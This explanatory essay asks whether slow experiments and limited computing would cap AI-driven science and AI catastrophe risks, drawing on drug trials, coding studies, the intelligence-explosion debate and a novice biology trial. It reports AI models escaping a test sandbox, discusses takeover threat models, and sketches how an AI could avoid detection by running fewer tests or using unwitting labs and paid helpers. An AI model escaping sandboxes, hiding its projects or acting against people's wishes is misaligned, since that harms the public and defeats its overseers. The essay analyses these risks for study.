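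Even in the rapid development of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, most of the time came after the design was finished. Moderna settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Designing it instantly would have saved only two days. Amodei says that approval took nine months and could arguably have taken about two. The trials finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could soon compare infections in the vaccine and placebo groups.

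Amodei's forecast for medicine assumes about one year per drug and "a few tries". Four tries in a row would take four years at that pace, well within his 5 to 10 years, but 42 years at the average pace of the last decade. So the forecast is plausible for infections and for drugs with large, early effects. For preventing a disease like Alzheimer's, which develops over many years, it depends on having a reliable early sign of whether a drug works.

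### More code, few more releases

Software development doesn't require tests on animals or patients, and AI systems already write a great deal of software, so it is a good place to measure what happens when one part of a job speeds up. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The study matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compared how their output changed.

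With all the tools together, including agents that work on their own, developers recorded 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to the code). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (finished versions for others to use). The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that people still have to review the code and decide what to release.

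They also looked at four large app stores. The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any store.

This was not a randomised experiment, and the researchers could measure quality only indirectly, so they could have missed gains that made releases better but not more numerous. Still, the study shows that a large gain in one step can become a small gain in the final product. If companies come to trust AI systems to review code, this bottleneck could loosen much faster than a drug trial could be shortened, because it is not a natural limit.

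### Can thinking replace computing power?

Computing power is a bottleneck in AI research because researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. Forethought and Epoch AI disagree about how much this bottleneck would slow a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware.

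The answer depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites figures that put labour at about 70 percent of spending on research and development. Suppose thinking increases a thousandfold while everything else stays the same. If it can't replace any of the other inputs, and the 70 percent is also its share of the time, the earlier formula gives a gain of 3.3 times. But the paper assumes that thinking can partly replace the rest, so that total research effort grows as the 0.7th power of thinking, and the gain is

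$$1000^{0.7} \approx 126.$$

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. Say that researchers' wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by using about 7 percent more computing per researcher, $\sigma$ is about 0.7. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually holds everything back. In the standard model, if both inputs start out equally important and computing stays fixed, even unlimited thinking can't speed research up by more than

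$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Epoch AI said it had no good estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research, so it used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing. That gives a maximum speed-up of about 5. Epoch concluded that, with this value, an intelligence explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Demirer and colleagues estimated a $\sigma$ of 0.25 between AI output and human effort in software. Using that value would lower the maximum speed-up to 1.26.

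Tom Davidson argues the Forethought side in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He thinks factories are a poor guide to what would happen in an intelligence explosion. Economists usually estimate $\sigma$ from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Finally, when an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same computers, so the supposedly fixed supply of experiments grows too.

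Davidson says the number of experiments close in size to the largest models has fallen considerably over the past ten years without slowing progress in algorithms. Davidson offers this as an answer to the objection that only such experiments count, and that they get more expensive as the models grow.

A commenter on his post challenges the model itself with a hypothetical AI company that has today's computers and one employee, Bob, who is as capable as a typical researcher but thinks ten times more slowly. Under the formula, with a low enough $\sigma$, even billions of superintelligent colleagues could make Bob's company only about four times as fast. Real AI companies are already far more than four times as fast as Bob's would be, so the formula can't hold from every starting point. Nobody knows how close today's companies are to the ceiling.

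Davidson thinks $\sigma$ for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the maximum speed-up at 32-fold or more. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could provide the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training compute in under a year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ in AI research directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted computing power, which means that thinking easily replaces computing and there is no ceiling. The estimate fell to roughly zero when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, which means that thinking can't replace such experiments at all.

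The data don't show which of the two is right. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, which looks like easy substitution. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. It also conflicts with Davidson's claim that that number has fallen.

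More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour in AI research, but leaves the computing needed for experiments to later studies. An AI company could learn more about how computing affects discovery by randomly assigning different computing budgets to similar research teams and comparing what they discover.

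## What these limits would mean for catastrophic risk

Kelly objected to a forecast in which a superintelligence emails orders to laboratories and has a revolutionary machine two days later. That forecast resembles a well-known story about how AI could overpower humanity. If experiments are as slow as Kelly thinks, nothing like that could happen in two days. But many accounts of AI catastrophe don't involve an invention, so a limit on discovery would do little to prevent the catastrophes they describe.

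### Which catastrophes need new science

The main accounts differ in how much new knowledge they need and in where somebody would have to test it.

| Account of the catastrophe | New knowledge it needs | Where the tests happen |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system suddenly overpowers everyone with a new technology | A great deal | Laboratories and factories |
| People make new biological or chemical weapons | A great deal | Laboratories |
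| AI systems improve their own software faster and faster | A great deal, but only about AI | Computers |
| People make known biological or chemical weapons | None, but it takes practical skill | Laboratories |
| People or AI systems attack computer networks | Only the flaws in particular programs | Computers |
| Governments use AI to watch and manipulate people | None | Nowhere in particular |
| AI systems with a lot of access act against people's wishes | None | Nowhere in particular |

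Cyberattacks don't require new science, and AI systems are already very good at finding the flaws that attackers use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own test, the model rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities.

Misaligned AI systems, which act against people's wishes, can do harm with whatever access they already have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as a separate threat from weapons. Anthropic has also tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, mostly on tasks that they could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Neither model needed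 a scientific discovery to get out. Mythos 5.2 did much better, but it also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, so it might behave differently elsewhere.

Self-improvement is harder to classify. It needs new ideas, but researchers can test those ideas on computers, so the main physical limit is computing power. Developers and observers disagree about how fast it is already happening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi disputes a similar judgement about Mythos 5.2. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI has made Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. The estimate was for a different, unreleased model of similar ability.

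### The reassuring argument

The journalist Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argued in 2023 that a superintelligent AI won't take over the world. He accepts that a million AI systems, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could design a rocket much sooner than human engineers. But somebody would still have to build and test it, because engineers have to check a simulated launch against a real one, just as biologists do with Kelly's simulated cells, and because a supplier might deliver a part that doesn't match its specification.

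Lee adds that a lot of useful knowledge is in private databases and employees' heads, not in any public text. A company would probably become suspicious if a stranger kept asking its staff oddly specific questions. Other people would have powerful AI systems too. Lee therefore expects a competitive economy with many AI systems, not a world that one of them controls.

titotal's analysis of the falling apple gives this argument some support. If a reasoner needs suitable observations, and often purpose-built equipment, then an AI system can't develop a decisive weapon just by thinking. It would have to get hold of equipment, and people might notice. But titotal doesn't draw that conclusion himself. He says that a real AI system would be nowhere near as constrained as one that has seen only a few pictures, and he doubts that his result will reassure anyone. He leaves the implications for AI safety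 to a later post.

The argument works well against a takeover within days that relies on new physics or biology, but less well against a slower one, because it then depends on people noticing the experiments and understanding what they are for.

### Tests that nobody recognises

People often can't tell what an experiment is for, even when they can see it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether the scientists were developing weapons or something legitimate, such as a vaccine, and said the scientists had taken steps to hide their purpose. In one case, it became more concerned after finding signs that the work was for a military research body.

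An AI system could have the same advantage if it had other people run its tests. Some commercial laboratories already accept orders from AI agents, and a technician who runs one ordinary-looking test may not know its purpose.

The number of tests also affects secrecy. If each test has a probability $q$ of alerting somebody, a project that needs $n$ tests stays secret with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

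If each test has a 5 percent risk of being detected, a project that needs 100 tests has a 0.6 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs 10 has a 60 percent chance. A reasoner that finds a way to run fewer tests therefore saves time and is much harder to catch. The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that somebody acts when a test is detected, which may be optimistic.

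An AI system might also avoid tests by using only methods that already work. Some of Lee's readers pointed out that a system no cleverer than a capable person could still run millions of copies of itself day and night, all working towards the same goal. It could earn money and pay people to do whatever it couldn't do itself. Lee replied that an AI system would be bad at persuading people to help, because it starts out with no friends and can't meet anyone in person. This is not very reassuring, because large organisations regularly fall for fraudulent emails from strangers, and staff would already know an AI system that their company had installed to handle its accounts.

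Lee's point about competition is stronger. If many systems are about equally capable, the others will work against one that misbehaves. But this works only if the others don't fail in the same way, and models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, as they did when they missed the same retracted papers.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic already has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which separate dangers that need new science from those that don't. According to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise and judgement to develop.

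The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, and that these limit how well it could replace scarce human experts. The company's reason isn't the model's lack of a laboratory, since the people it might help could have one.

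*Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

Anthropic released a more capable model, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, and again decided that it was below CB-2. The passages thezvi quotes from its card describe an exercise in which people worked with the model for up to 16 hours on difficult research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work, which looks a lot like the lack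 of "scientific taste" that physicists complain about.

thezvi agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to say what score would have led to the opposite one. The wording of the threshold has changed as well. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to be about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, whereas a model now has to be able to replace world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The same blogger, thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks that replacing experts is a reasonable scenario to focus on but worries about ignoring every other route. This is a fair worry, because a model might help to produce something new without working the way a human specialist does.

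### A trial with 153 novices

Making a known weapon takes practical skill as well as instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together represent a common procedure in virology. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters.

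Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). This is very weak evidence that the models made no difference, because hardly anybody succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time.

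On one of the five tasks, growing human cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it.

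The participants' experience suggests why a model that does well on written biology tests may not help a novice much. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. A video can show careful hand movements that are hard to describe in text. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong, and the models were often wrong in a task that involved analysing DNA sequences. By the end, participants with AI thought it had helped them less than they had believed in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

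Novices found most of the work harder than the researchers had expected, but they found growing cells easier. More than half of those without AI learned to do it, although biologists usually learn this skill from a teacher. The human record includes videos, so it evidently contains more practical skill than its text alone.

The results may not hold for newer models. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in its last weeks. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic says Opus 4 couldn't give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, while its newer models can handle far more complex science. People are also getting more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial could also have made the work look easier than it is, because the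 participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials.

### What a limit on discovery would delay

If even a very capable reasoner needs new experiments to make discoveries, that would delay, but not rule out, new biological and chemical weapons and a takeover that depends on a new technology. The delay could be years where each round of tests has to wait for living things to grow, and much shorter where a better reasoner needs only a few quick tests. A limit on computing power would slow AI systems that improve themselves, but slow experiments in biology would not.

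The other dangers would not change. Even if the record claim were true, the human record would still describe existing weapons, common software flaws and methods of mass surveillance. The imitation claim would not help much either, because a system that only matched the best human specialists could still give advice as good as theirs to thousands of people at once.

Slow experiments could make some of these dangers worse, because defenders also need discoveries. Someone can use a known disease as a weapon without waiting for research, but doctors who need a new vaccine against it have to wait for trials. Safety research has the same problem. The novice trial took eight weeks, so an identical trial started on the day Opus 5.5 came out would still have been running when Anthropic replaced that model with the stronger Mythos 5.2 less than seven weeks later.

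Software is an exception, because defenders can test a repair as quickly as attackers can test an attack. Mozilla has spent 2026 using successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser. Help Net Security quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs to find, although Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1.
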